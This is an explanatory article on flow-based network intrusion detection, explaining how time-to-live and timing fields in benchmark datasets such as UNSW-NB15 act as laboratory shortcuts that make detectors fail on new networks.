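# Time-Dependent Features in Network Intrusion Detection and Why Detectors Fail on New Networks

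## What does a flow-based intrusion detector see?

A network intrusion detection system monitors a computer network's traffic and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. Signature-based systems compare the traffic with a database of known attacks. *Temporal Analysis of NetFlow Datasets for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Luay, Layeghy and colleagues, 2025) explains that these systems detect known attacks accurately but struggle with variations on them and with new attacks. Many researchers therefore build detectors with machine learning, using a training program to find a rule that separates examples of attack traffic from examples of ordinary traffic.

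Such detectors get nearly perfect scores in most published tests. In *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets*, Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann (2021) trained detectors that correctly classified 99.73% of the connections in one public dataset and 99.35% in another, but in each case the training and test examples came from the same recording of the same laboratory network. Detectors often score much lower on traffic from an unfamiliar network. One suspected reason is that they rely on time-related fields, such as the length of a connection, the pauses between its packets or the moment it began. Those fields can separate attacks from normal traffic because of how the researchers set up the laboratory, and when that happens, the rule a detector learns from them is useless on other networks.

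### From packets to a flow record

Computers exchange data in packets. Each packet has a header, with addresses and other delivery information, and a payload, with the content. Inspecting payloads for intrusions takes a lot of computing power on a busy link, raises privacy problems and reveals little when the sender has encrypted the content. El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026) attribute the shift to flow records to these constraints in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*. A flow record is a one-line summary of a connection between two machines that lists the protocol, bytes, packets, duration and similar fields.

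The usual format for flow records is NetFlow, which Darren Kerr and Barry Bruins of Cisco introduced in 1996. *Cisco Systems NetFlow Services Export Version 9* (Claise, 2004) specifies the version used for the datasets in this field. The exporter, a router or dedicated probe, monitors passing packets and groups those that have the same source and destination addresses, source and destination ports, and transport protocol, together called the five-tuple. It keeps running totals for each group and sends the finished record to a collector, which stores it.

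Claise lists four events that can end a record. The exporter may detect that the connection has closed, receive no further packets for a set period, or run short of memory. During a long connection, it also sends a record at regular intervals. Network operators choose the time limits, so one long connection can produce a single record on one network and many shorter ones on another, each with its own duration.

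Hugging Face's *UNSW NB15*, an online copy of a widely used dataset, contains this record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Source address and port | 59.166.0.0, port 1390 |
| Destination address and port | 149.171.126.6, port 53 |
| Transport protocol | UDP |
| Application protocol | DNS |
| Duration | 0.001055 seconds |
| Bytes sent / returned | 132 / 164 |
| Packets sent / returned | 2 / 2 |
| Time-to-live, source / destination | 31 / 29 |
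| Bits per second, sent / returned | 500,474 / 621,801 |

This was a lookup in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numeric addresses. Two packets went each way, and the exchange took about a thousandth of a second. The name the first machine looked up is in the payload, so it does not appear here.

Even the rates depend on the software. The rate of 500,474 bits per second is 66 bytes, half of the 132 sent, multiplied by eight and divided by 0.001055 seconds. The software evidently left one of the two packets out of the calculation. A tool that counted both would report twice the rate for the same connection.

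### From a flow record to a label

Each record needs a label before a training program can learn from it. Sarhan and colleagues assign labels automatically by looking up each record's five-tuple in the list of staged attacks that the dataset's makers publish. A record that matches gets the label 1 and the name of the attack type, and every other record gets a 0 for benign.

Supervised classification trains a program on labelled examples so that it can label new ones. The 2021 experiments used Extra Trees, which combines many randomised decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the duration is below two milliseconds, that ends in a label. The questions can use any field whose values differ between the two labels, even one unrelated to the attack itself.

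The most obvious shortcut for the trees would be to identify the attackers' machines, so Sarhan and colleagues deleted addresses, ports and timestamps before training. They then trained on 70% of the records and tested on the other 30%, which is a same-dataset test. In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a detector on one network or dataset, the source, and test it on a different one, the target, without retraining.

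Most detectors classify each record separately. El Mahdaouy and colleagues consider this a weakness, since the evidence of a real attack may be spread across many connections over minutes or days. Relying on the fields of a single record also means that a few unreliable fields can strongly affect the result.

### Time-to-live, measured times and timestamps

A time-dependent feature is any flow field that has "time" in its name or is measured in units of time. The term covers three families of fields with little in common.

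**Time-to-live (TTL)** is a hop counter in the header of each packet. The sender sets it to at most 255, and every router on the way subtracts at least one. If it reaches zero, the router discards the packet, so packets cannot circulate forever. The TTL in a flow record is the value left when the packet passed the recording point, which was 31 for the client's packets in the DNS lookup and 29 for the replies. In practice, this value depends on the starting number and how many routers the packet crossed, not on how long the trip took.

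The misleading name comes from an early plan to measure time. In a post titled *TTL* on an internet history mailing list, Jack Haverty (2020) recalled that the engineers who defined the header wanted to limit a packet's lifetime in units such as milliseconds. Hops were the best measure they could implement, so the field was a placeholder. The 1981 Internet Protocol standard still gave the unit as seconds, but required every machine on the route to subtract at least one (quoted in RFC Editor, *RFC Errata*, 2019). Baker (1995), in *Requirements for IP Version 4 Routers*, made the timing function optional because router makers objected that it was difficult to implement. That document describes the field as "effectively a hop count limit" (reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia, *Time to Live (TTL)*). The designers of IPv6, the next version of the protocol, renamed the field Hop Limit.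 Deering and Hinden (2017), in *Internet Protocol, Version 6 (IPv6) Specification*, write that very few implementations of the older protocol had ever limited packet lifetime as the standard required.

**Measured times** are the most obvious time-dependent features. Duration is the time from a flow's first packet to its last. A packet gap, or inter-arrival time, is the time between consecutive packets. Round-trip time is the time between sending a message and receiving the reply. Rates also belong here because they are bytes or bits divided by a duration, so anything unusual in the duration affects the rate. An attacker's program influences all these values, but so do the distance between the machines, the speed of the links and the amount of other traffic.

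**Timestamps** record when a flow began or ended, often as the number of milliseconds since 1 January 1970. A later flow on any network can have the same duration as an earlier one, but never the same start time.

### The four benchmark datasets

Labelled traffic from real networks is hard to get because owners have security and privacy reasons not to share it, and the attacks in it do not come labelled. Researchers therefore build testbeds, laboratory networks on which they stage attacks and normal activity, and publish the recordings as benchmark datasets. Four of these datasets dominate the research on moving detectors between networks.

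The Cyber Range Lab of the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Canberra created UNSW-NB15 in 2015. It generated traffic with IXIA PerfectStorm, a commercial tool, and captured 100 GB of packets. UNSW describes the normal traffic as real, but *UNSW-NB15*, an entry in FKIE-CAD's catalogue of datasets, calls it synthetic. The second description fits better, since the generator was used for both the normal and the attack traffic. The catalogue lists fewer than 45 machines and 31 hours of recording.

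The BoT-IoT dataset came from the same laboratory in 2018. It covers botnets, which are groups of hijacked machines under an attacker's control, in the internet of things, meaning networked sensors and appliances. *Towards the Development of Realistic Botnet Dataset in the Internet of Things* (Koroniotis, Moustafa and colleagues, 2018) describes a network of virtual machines, four of which carried out the attacks using Kali, a version of Linux that comes with attack tools. Node-RED simulated the sensors, and the traffic generator Ostinato produced most of the normal traffic. A firewall managed access by source and destination address to keep the labels valid. This helps accuracy, but it ties the labels closely to a handful of machines, and so to any fixed property of those machines.

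ToN-IoT followed a year or two later. It extends the laboratory's testbed with ordinary office computers, more attack types and logs from the machines themselves. *Gotham Testbed* (2022), which reviews earlier testbeds, reports that Node-RED again generated the sensor messages and Ostinato generated the rest of the normal traffic.

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* describes CSE-CIC-IDS2018 as a collaboration between the institute and the Communications Security Establishment, a Canadian government agency. The testbed is the largest of the four, with 450 machines and about five days of recording, according to FKIE-CAD's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018*. The victim network imitates an organisation with five departments and a server room, and the attacks come from machines outside it. Software modelled on the habits of human users generated the benign traffic.

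Three of the four datasets come from one laboratory, and BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT share their traffic generators. Good transfer between those two is therefore weaker evidence that a detector will work on a new network than good transfer between either of them and the Canadian dataset.

The datasets also contain different attacks. UNSW-NB15 has nine types, including fuzzers (programs that send random data to make a system crash), worms and shellcode. ToN-IoT also has nine, including ransomware, password attacks and cross-site scripting. BoT-IoT has only four, and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 has six in its NetFlow form. Denial of service, in which the attacker overloads a machine, is the only type in all four datasets. The same attack can also have different names. Probing a network is "reconnaissance" in UNSW-NB15 and BoT-IoT but "scanning" in ToN-IoT. A detector that learned its attack types from UNSW-NB15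 cannot label a flow as ransomware, because that dataset has no such type. Most studies that move a detector between datasets avoid this problem by merging all the attack types and labelling each flow only as attack or benign.

### One feature set for all four

Differences in the fields were a bigger obstacle than differences in the attacks. Each of the four datasets had between 42 and 75 fields, which its makers had chosen with their own tools, and Sarhan and colleagues found only three fields that all four shared. No one could train a detector on one dataset and run it on another without first rebuilding the data.

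Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2020), in *NetFlow Datasets for Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, did the rebuilding. They took the original packet captures, which the makers had published, and ran them through nProbe, a program that turns packets into NetFlow records. The same group has since released two larger versions. (These version numbers belong to the datasets. The underlying format is NetFlow version 9 in the first two releases.)

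| Dataset version | Fields | TTL | Measured times | Timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2020) | 12 | none | flow duration | none |
| 2 (2021) | 43 | minimum and maximum | three durations, four rates | none |
| 3 (2025) | 53 | minimum and maximum | as version 2, plus eight packet-gap statistics | start and end |

Version 1 holds the five-tuple, the application protocol, the TCP flags (markers that open and close connections), the bytes and packets in each direction, and the duration. Version 2 adds packet sizes, retransmissions, protocol-specific details, and the minimum and maximum TTL of the packets in a flow. Claise's list of standard fields has no TTL, so a detector that depends on it needs an exporter that goes beyond the 2004 specification. Version 2 also has a field for the TTL of a DNS answer. Unlike a packet's TTL, this is a length of time, the number of seconds a computer may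 keep the answer.

Sarhan and colleagues removed the TTL fields from UNSW-NB15 before training, citing their "extreme correlation with the labels". They did not do the same for the other three datasets.

CICFlowMeter, the tool that produced the original fields of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, is an alternative to NetFlow. *Evaluating Standard Feature Sets Towards Increased Generalisability and Explainability* (Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann, 2021) used it to convert BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT into a second common format with 83 fields.

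Conversion had a side effect that is easy to overlook. The share of attacks changed from version to version, as the figures in the 2020 paper and in the University of Queensland's *NetFlow v3 Datasets* show:

| Dataset | Original | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 12.7% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 16.9% | 12.1% | 12.0% | 12.9% |
| ToN-IoT | 96.4% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 39.0% |
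| BoT-IoT | 99.99% | 97.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The number of records varies even more. BoT-IoT has 600,100 in version 1, 37.8 million in version 2 and 17.0 million in version 3. All three versions come from the same public captures, so the difference must come from which packets the conversion included and how it split them into records. Depending on the version, "ToN-IoT" in a paper can mean a dataset of mostly attacks or one of mostly benign traffic, which directly affects the scores.

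### How researchers score a detector

Suppose a detector reads 1,000 flow records, of which 100 are attacks.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks | 90 | 10 |
| 900 benign flows | 45 | 855 |

The common metrics all come from these four counts, which form a confusion matrix.

- **Recall** is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 90/100 = 0.90. Some papers call it the detection rate.
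- **Precision** is the share of flagged flows that are attacks: 90/135 = 0.67.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.77.
- **False positive rate**, or false alarm rate, is the share of benign flows that the detector flags: 45/900 = 0.05.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of recall and the share of benign flows that the detector passes: (0.90 + 0.95)/2 = 0.925.

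Most detectors give each record a score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, and AUC is the area under the curve that plots one against the other. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign flow, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If a researcher calculates AUC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores, the result is the balanced accuracy. This seems to have happened in the 2021 paper on the 43-field set, which reports a recall of 100.00% and a false positive rate of 0.26% for BoT-IoT. These give a balanced accuracy of 0.9987, exactly the AUC in the same row.

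F1 needs the most care because it depends on the share of attacks. A detector that flags every flow has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of attacks, p, so its F1 is 2p/(1+p). This baseline scores 0.18 in the example above, but 0.998 on version 2 of BoT-IoT, which leaves almost no room for a trained detector to do better. On ToN-IoT, it falls from 0.98 in the original dataset to 0.56 in version 3. Balanced accuracy does not have this problem, because flagging everything always scores 0.5.

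Precision also falls when a detector moves to a network where attacks are rarer, even if its recall and false positive rate stay at 0.90 and 0.05. If only one flow in 1,000 is an attack, the detector catches 90 of the 100 attacks among 100,000 flows and raises 4,995 false alarms. Precision drops from 67% to under 2%, and F1 from 0.77 to 0.03.

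## Why can a time-to-live value give away the attacks?

Sarhan and colleagues deleted the TTL fields from the UNSW-NB15 dataset because those fields nearly duplicated the labels. The match comes from which machines sent the traffic and where they were in the network. TTL otherwise has no obvious connection with malice, since routers subtract one from it in every packet they forward, whether or not an attacker sent it.

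### Start values and hops

Makers of operating systems choose their own default start values for the TTL. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, give the common ones as 64 for Linux and Mac computers, 128 for Windows and 255 for some network hardware. An older list in *Hop-Count Filtering* (Jin, Wang and Shin, 2003) also includes 30, 32 and 60. The value at the recording point follows from a subtraction:

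observed TTL = start value − routers crossed

The observed TTL is usually enough to work out both the starting value and the number of routers crossed, because the common starting values mostly lie far apart and few machines on the internet are more than 30 hops from each other. A packet that arrives with a TTL of 112 could have started at 128 or 255, but 255 would mean that it had crossed 143 routers. It almost certainly started at 128 and crossed 16. The observed value therefore allows a good guess at both the sender's operating system and its distance.

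TTL values vary widely on a busy real network. Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2016), in *Carrier-Grade Anomaly Detection Using Time-to-Live Header Information*, recorded two weeks of packets entering the Munich Scientific Network, which connects about 100,000 researchers and students to the internet, and counted how many sending addresses used each TTL. The most common value was 50, which fits a starting value of 64 and 14 hops, but it made up only 8.4% of the total. The ten most common values together made up 44%.

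A testbed has far fewer machines and routes than a real network, so it may produce only a handful of TTL values. In a testbed where every machine runs Linux, packets from a simulated office one router away from the recording point arrive with a TTL of 63, and packets from an attacker three routers away arrive with 61. A training program that looks for differences between the labels will find that flagging 61 and passing 63 separates them perfectly. If the researchers had swapped the two positions, the same attacks would have produced the opposite rule. Different operating systems create a wider gap. With a Windows office and a Linux attacker, each one router away, the values are 127 and 63.

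### The values in UNSW-NB15

The original UNSW-NB15 files have three fields based on TTL. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024) defines `sttl` as the TTL of packets from source to destination and `dttl` as the TTL of packets going back. The third, `ct_state_ttl`, is a number that depends on the state of the connection (whether it closed normally, for example) and on which ranges the other two fall into.

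FKIE-CAD's catalogue entry on the dataset reproduces ten raw records, and Hugging Face shows several more. The last column below is reconstructed from the common starting TTL values.

| Traffic | `sttl` | `dttl` | Likely arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six benign records (email, DNS, web and others) | 31 | 29 | 32 − 1 and 32 − 3 |
| Exploit against a web server | 254 | 252 | 255 − 1 and 255 − 3 |
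| Three attack records with no reply | 254 | 0 | 255 − 1, nothing came back |
| Windows Metafile exploit | 62 | 252 | 64 − 2 and 255 − 3 |

A starting TTL of 64 cannot explain the benign value of 31, because the packets would have had to cross 33 routers and the testbed has only two. The third row has zeros because the victim sent no packets back, so there was no TTL to record. In those cases `dttl` doesn't measure distance but shows whether the victim answered, which is at least related to what happened in the attack.

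If the reconstruction is right, the benign and attack packets in the first two rows crossed the same number of routers, one on the way out and three on the way back. Only their starting TTLs differ, 32 for the benign machines and 255 for the machines involved in the attack. Checking whether `sttl` is above 46 classifies every record in the table correctly. The combined field, `ct_state_ttl`, does equally well on the ten catalogue records, where it is 0 for all the benign flows and 1 or 2 for all the attacks.

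### One field against 38

Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann (2021) came across the problem by accident in *Feature Analysis for Machine Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection*. They were studying how few fields a detector needs, since collecting and storing each one takes resources. They used UNSW-NB15, ToN-IoT and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, each in its original form and in the first NetFlow version. As in their other experiments, they first deleted addresses, ports and timestamps.

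They ranked the fields of each dataset using three methods. The ten catalogue records illustrate how each method works. Six are benign, with an `sttl` of 31, and four are attacks, with an `sttl` of 254.

- **Chi-square** compares the counts in the data with the counts one would expect if the field and the label were unrelated. It adds up (observed − expected)² / expected. If `sttl` had nothing to do with the label, about 3.6 of the ten records would be benign with a value of 31. The actual number is 6, and the total over all four combinations is 10, the highest possible for ten records.
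- **Information gain** is the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains once the field is known. Six benign records and four attacks give an uncertainty of 0.97 bits. Knowing `sttl` reduces it to zero, so the gain is the full 0.97 bits.
- **Correlation** measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. Here it is 1.

The full dataset is less tidy than ten records, but the TTL fields still came out on top. Their ranks among the 38 fields were:

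| Ranking method | `sttl` | `ct_state_ttl` | `dttl` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gain | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Correlation | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Sarhan and colleagues then trained a small neural network and a random forest as detectors. The neural network had three hidden layers of ten nodes each, and the random forest took a vote among 50 decision trees, each trained on a different sample of the data. They gave each detector only the top-ranked field, then the top two, and so on up to fifteen, measuring AUC each time.

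On UNSW-NB15, both detectors reached their best AUC with one field, and adding more brought no significant improvement. Sarhan and colleagues then tested the three TTL fields one at a time. Any one of them gave a score close to that of all 38 fields together, and the random forest did slightly better with a single TTL field than with the full set. They found it strange that one hop counter could match everything else in the record. The random forest's slight gain did not surprise them, because irrelevant fields can make that model worse.

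They could think of no plausible reason why TTL would be so informative about attacks on a working network. They suggested that the cause was the design of the testbed, for instance where its builders had placed the attacking and victim machines. They compared the field to a "hidden label" and recommended removing all three TTL fields from UNSW-NB15 before testing a detector.

Two other teams found a similarly large effect with different methods. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) found that the protocol and TTL fields alone separate benign from malicious flows with 98% accuracy. *Castles Built on Sand* (D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues, 2023) tested every field of 17 security datasets with a model that used only that field and one cut-off value. On UNSW-NB15 the two best fields were `sttl` and `ct_state_ttl`, each with an AUC above 0.85.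 These scores are high for a single comparison but lower than the random forest's score in the 2021 study. A forest can treat several ranges of TTL values differently, while a single cut-off divides them into two groups. This study and the 2021 study also split the data into training and test sets differently, so their scores are not directly comparable.

### Placement or operating system?

Flood and colleagues think TTL accidentally identifies operating systems, which is a more specific explanation than the placement of the machines. They report that in the exploits category, the attacked machines run a clearly different mix of operating systems from the machines that receive benign traffic.

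The raw records fit this explanation better. Benign and attack traffic have different start values but appear to have the same hop counts, which would differ if distance were responsible. In the published samples, benign traffic also goes to addresses ending in 2 to 8 and attacks go to addresses ending in 10 to 18, which suggests separate groups of machines.

Outsiders cannot settle the question, because UNSW never disclosed which operating systems the machines ran. According to FKIE-CAD, the IXIA tool controlled three virtual servers, two of which generated normal traffic while the third generated the attacks. The start values could therefore be settings in the traffic generator that have little to do with any real operating system. The unusual value of 62 in the Windows Metafile exploit may be another sign of this, since it suggests that one attack had a different start value from others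 sent by the same group of addresses. The cause makes little difference to a detector, which learns to associate certain values with attacks whether they came from distance, an operating system or a setting in the traffic generator.

An experiment by Flood and colleagues shows how little the TTL field has to do with the attacks themselves. To test a published method for disguising attack flows, which alters fields step by step using detailed knowledge of the detector, they compared it with a crude disguise that needs no such knowledge. They changed every attack flow in UNSW-NB15 to use UDP, a simple transport protocol, and the TTL values of benign traffic. The crude disguise evaded five neural networks and a decision tree every time. The published method succeeded in 79% of cases when transferred from one neural network to another, and in 17% against the decision tree. The experiment only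 changed rows in a data file, and some of the attacks might not work over UDP. Changing the TTL would be easy in practice, though, because the sender chooses the starting value.

### The scores without TTL

Sarhan and colleagues repeated their experiment on the remaining 35 fields of UNSW-NB15. They also measured the smaller set of fields that gave each detector its best AUC, and this set had seven fields in both cases.

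| Detector | Fields | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 35 | 99.64% | 3.21% | 0.76 | 0.989 |
| Neural network | 7 | 99.14% | 3.50% | 0.74 | 0.984 |
| Random forest | 35 | 91.95% | 0.36% | 0.92 | 0.958 |
| Random forest | 7 | 97.31% | 1.31% | 0.87 | 0.980 |

The two detectors' AUCs aren't comparable because they seem to have been calculated differently. The random forest's AUCs exactly equal its balanced accuracies, so they evidently come from yes-or-no verdicts. With 35 fields, the neural network's balanced accuracy is 0.982, below its reported AUC of 0.989, so that AUC probably came from scores. The neural network has the higher AUC, but the random forest has a much higher F1. The neural network flagged nearly all the attacks, but its recall and F1 imply a precision of about 0.61, so roughly four in ten of its alarms were false.

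High scores on the remaining fields mean that TTL was not the only strong predictor in UNSW-NB15. On the first NetFlow version of the dataset, which had no TTL field, a random forest using just the TCP flags and the bytes sent in each direction still reached an AUC of 0.981. The drop in performance was clearer with the one-cut models of D'hooge and colleagues. After they removed the TTL fields and other suspect ones, the best single field had an AUC of 0.781, about 0.1 lower than before.

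The small drop in Sarhan and colleagues' results may mean that the remaining fields describe real differences between attacks and normal activity, or that they contain further traces of the laboratory. A same-dataset test cannot distinguish these explanations, because both kinds of information are equally useful on held-out flows from the same recording. Flood and colleagues give an example of a laboratory trace in another field, the initial TCP window, which is the amount of data a machine offers to accept at the start of a connection. The operating system or program sets a default for this field, as it does for the TTL. A random forest that used only the initial window detected one denial-of-service attack in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 almost perfectly. In the earlier CIC-IDS2017 dataset, which contains the same attack, the equivalent model classified no attack flows correctly.

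A detector trained with TTL can learn the TTL rule even if other fields would have worked almost as well. Its score on the same dataset will barely differ from that of a detector trained without TTL, so a good score without the field doesn't show that the first detector ignores it. Removing TTL doesn't fully fix the problem. When Atif and Ali dropped only the two TTL fields from the NetFlow version, their detector still missed 97% of the attacks in a different dataset.

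### The best attack indicator

Before 2021, researchers had seen the same strong signal and considered it a good result. Sarhan and colleagues list three feature-selection papers that reported `sttl` as the most relevant field for detecting attacks: Janarthanan and Zargari (2017), Al-Zewairi and colleagues (2017), and Zhang and colleagues (2018). Al-Zewairi's team reached 98.99% accuracy with the top fifth of the fields, and Zhang's team reached 98.80% with ten. Sarhan and colleagues found no discussion in either paper of why a hop counter would be so useful.

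*Towards Developing Network forensic mechanism for Botnet Activities in the IoT* (2017) describes a method for investigating botnets that uses features selected by information gain from a combined set of 257,673 UNSW-NB15 records. The selection included the same fields, `ct_state_ttl`, with a gain of 0.454, and `sttl`, with 0.444, which probably reflected which machines IXIA had used.

These methods worked as intended, but they measure only how well a field predicts the label in the data at hand, not whether the relationship would hold elsewhere. A shortcut that separates the labels perfectly will therefore rank highest. Selection can make the problem worse by keeping the shortcut and discarding weaker fields that might have worked on another network.

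The practice persisted for years. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers that used the popular benchmark datasets and appeared at well-regarded conferences. The large majority assumed that the data contained no such fields, and few checked which fields their detectors depended on. The 1999 DARPA recordings, an older benchmark, also had a TTL artefact.

### Hop counts as a check on forged addresses

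One reasonable objection to deleting TTL everywhere is that security engineers have used it, with good reason, to detect attacks since long before these datasets existed.

In a flooding attack, the attacker often writes false source addresses into the packets to hide where they come from. The attacker can forge any field in the header but cannot control how many routers the packets cross. Jin and colleagues built a filter on this fact. It runs on the server under attack and keeps a table of the usual number of hops from each group of client addresses. For each packet, it

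1. reads the source address and the TTL;
2. infers the start value, by taking the smallest common one above the observed TTL;
3. subtracts to get the hop count;
4. looks up the hop count stored for that address, and treats the packet as forged if the two differ.

Suppose a client's packets normally arrive with a TTL of 112, so the table lists the client at 16 hops. An attacker ten hops away uses a Linux machine to send a packet with the client's address, and it arrives with a TTL of 54. The start values 60 and 64 are too close together to tell apart, so the filter tries both and gets 6 and 10 hops. Neither matches 16, so the filter treats the packet as forged. To limit mistakes, it discards packets only after it has detected an attack, and at other times it just counts mismatches.

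The method needs hop counts that stay stable and vary between clients. Jin and colleagues checked both with measurements of real internet routes. Of 10,814 routes followed in early 2003, 95% had fewer than five observable changes a day. At each of 47 measuring points, no more than about 10% of addresses shared the same hop count. The researchers concluded from these data that the filter would recognise close to 90% of forged packets.

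An attacker who knows about the filter can try to choose a start value that gets past it. If the normal start value is *I*, the client whose address is forged is *h*<sub>s</sub> hops from the server, and the attacker is *h*<sub>z</sub> hops away, the correct choice is *I* − (*h*<sub>s</sub> − *h*<sub>z</sub>). In the example, where the normal start value is 64, the attacker should use 64 − (16 − 10) = 58. The packet then arrives with 48, like a real one from 16 hops away. The attacker can easily measure *h*<sub>z</sub>, but needs *h*<sub>s</sub> for every forged address, and attackers often forge addresses at random across the whole internet.

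Earlier evaluations had relied on route measurements and artificial attacks, so Scheitle and colleagues tested the idea on live traffic, with less favourable results. Only 69% of the IPv4 addresses that sent more than one packet had a single stable TTL, so a strict check would raise many false alarms. A looser check lets more forgeries through. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of traffic with TTL value *i*, the chance that two random senders have the same TTL is the sum of all the *p*<sub>i</sub>². In the Munich data, this was 2.95% for an exact match and 12.46% if the check accepts values up to two apart. Comparing hop counts instead of raw TTL values raised the figures to 6.59% and 29.51%, because it discards the starting value. The researchers expected a difficult trade-off between false alarms and missed forgeries, and considered the method more promising for confirming that a packet came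 from its stated address.

Their recording also contained a real attack. In less than an hour, packets arrived from about 160 million addresses, one from each, almost all to the port for web traffic. Of these packets, 99.95% had one of only five TTL values, and the addresses behind each value belonged to at least 240 countries. Senders in so many countries could not all be the same distance from Munich, so Scheitle and colleagues concluded that five machines had sent the packets with fake source addresses.

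### Comparing with the sender and comparing with a fixed number

Both methods rely on comparing TTL values with other data, so neither needs a rule about which values are dangerous. The filter compares a packet's hop count with the usual one for its stated source, so a value of 254 raises no suspicion if that source has always sent 254. The Munich team compared the spread of TTL values with the spread of countries.

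A detector trained on UNSW-NB15 cannot look up what TTL is normal for a sender, because researchers delete the addresses before training, for good reasons. It can only compare the TTL with fixed numbers from the training data. The TTL then partly replaces the address, since it indicates which group of laboratory machines a flow came from.

A fixed TTL threshold works in one special case, a 2007 internet standard by Gill and colleagues that protects connections between neighbouring routers. Both routers send their packets with a TTL of 255 and accept only packets that arrive with 255. Packets from further away arrive with a lower TTL because they have crossed at least one other router. The threshold is reliable because the operators at both ends set the starting value and the protocol requires each router that forwards a packet to lower its TTL. There is no similar guarantee that attackers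 will use 255 and ordinary users 32.

A rule without such a guarantee can fail on the Munich traffic. Training programs often place a cut halfway between two neighbouring values. If the training records have an `sttl` of 31 for benign traffic and 254 for attacks, the cut is at 142.5, and the detector flags anything above it. The ten most common TTL values in Munich range from 39 to 119, so the detector would pass all of them, whatever the packets contained. If the training data also include the exploit records with a value of 62, the cut moves to 46.5, and the detector would flag nine of the ten.

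## What do durations, packet gaps and timestamps reveal about a recording?

Unlike TTL, durations, packet gaps and rates measure time, but they depend on the network, the sending program and the exporter as well as on the attack. Timestamps have even less to do with the attack, because in a testbed they follow the researchers' schedule.

### Path delay, link speed and the pace of a tool

In many network exchanges, one machine sends a message and waits for the reply before sending the next. The duration of such an exchange is roughly the number of round trips multiplied by the round-trip time. An exchange of five round trips lasts 5 milliseconds (ms) between neighbouring machines with a round-trip time of 1 ms, and 400 ms between distant machines with a round-trip time of 80 ms.

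Suppose a testbed's attacker is 1 ms from the victim, while the simulated office staff use a server 80 ms away. Attacks and benign flows both take five round trips, so the attacks last 5 ms and the benign flows 400 ms. A decision tree that flags everything under 100 ms classifies every record correctly. On a second network, the staff use a local server and the attackers connect from abroad. The attacks now last 400 ms and the benign flows 5 ms, so the detector flags the staff's traffic and misses the attacks.

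Link speed has a similar effect on larger transfers. *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti, 2022) describes two organisations that send the same 100 MB file with the same protocol and ports. The transfer takes 8 seconds on a link of 100 megabits per second and 800 seconds on a link of 1 megabit per second, so the rate fields also differ by a factor of 100.

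The attacker's program affects timing, but whoever runs it can usually change the pace. A password-guessing tool that makes ten guesses over one connection finishes in about a second if it pauses for a tenth of a second after each guess, and in over a minute and a half if it pauses for ten seconds. If the researchers ran the tool at one speed, the training data contain the attack only at that speed.

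Durations, gaps and timestamps depend partly on the measuring equipment, as *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (Pekár, Plný and Hynek, 2026) describes in detail. If packets arrive 100 microseconds apart and the clock only records whole milliseconds, many of the gaps are recorded as zero. On busy links, some exporters read only one packet in every *N* to reduce their workload. If a flow sends a packet every 10 ms and the exporter reads one in 100, the average recorded gap is about a second. Sampling can also miss very short flows entirely. Congestion and the exporter's position change the gaps too, but affect packet sizes much less. Tools also define duration differently. Some measure from the packet that opens a TCP connection to the one that closes it, and others from the first packet they see to the last.

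### How timeouts cut up a connection

The idle timeout ends a flow record when no packets have arrived for a set time, and the active timeout ends it when the connection has lasted longer than a set limit. Pekár and colleagues give typical idle timeouts of 15 to 30 seconds on fast networks and 60 to 120 seconds on quieter ones, and typical active timeouts of 5 to 30 minutes.

An hour-long session becomes 30 two-minute records with an active timeout of 120 seconds, but only 2 half-hour records with a timeout of 30 minutes. A detector trained on a network with the shorter timeout has no training examples longer than 120 seconds, so any rule it learned about long flows comes from a much narrower range of durations than a network with the longer timeout produces. Each record is a training example, so the timeout also changes the share of attacks in the dataset if the session was malicious. Only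 the first record contains the packets that opened the connection, and only the last contains those that closed it.

An idle timeout splits a connection at any pause longer than the timeout. If a user stops for 45 seconds to read a page, a 30-second timeout produces two records and a 60-second timeout produces one. The timeout also affects records of floods. *Assessing the Impact of a Supervised Classification Filter* (2023) points out that denial-of-service traffic typically lacks the packet that closes a TCP connection, so the exporter waits for a timeout, usually of 30 to 120 seconds. The recorded duration ends with the last packet, so it excludes the wait. But if another packet with the same five-tuple arrives during the wait, the exporter adds it to the record.

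Apruzzese and colleagues suggest three ways to make durations comparable between datasets with different limits. All three start from the smallest of the datasets' maximum durations.

- **Remove outliers.** If nearly all flows are much shorter than the limit, delete the few long ones. Apruzzese and colleagues chose this for their own experiments.
- **Cap the value.** Reduce any longer duration to the limit, but keep the original for calculating rates.
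- **Split the flow.** With a limit of 300 seconds, turn a 700-second flow into records of 300, 300 and 100 seconds and divide its bytes and packets proportionally.

These methods correct only for the exporter. They would not change a flow that lasts 5 ms on one network and 400 ms on another, because both durations are below every limit.

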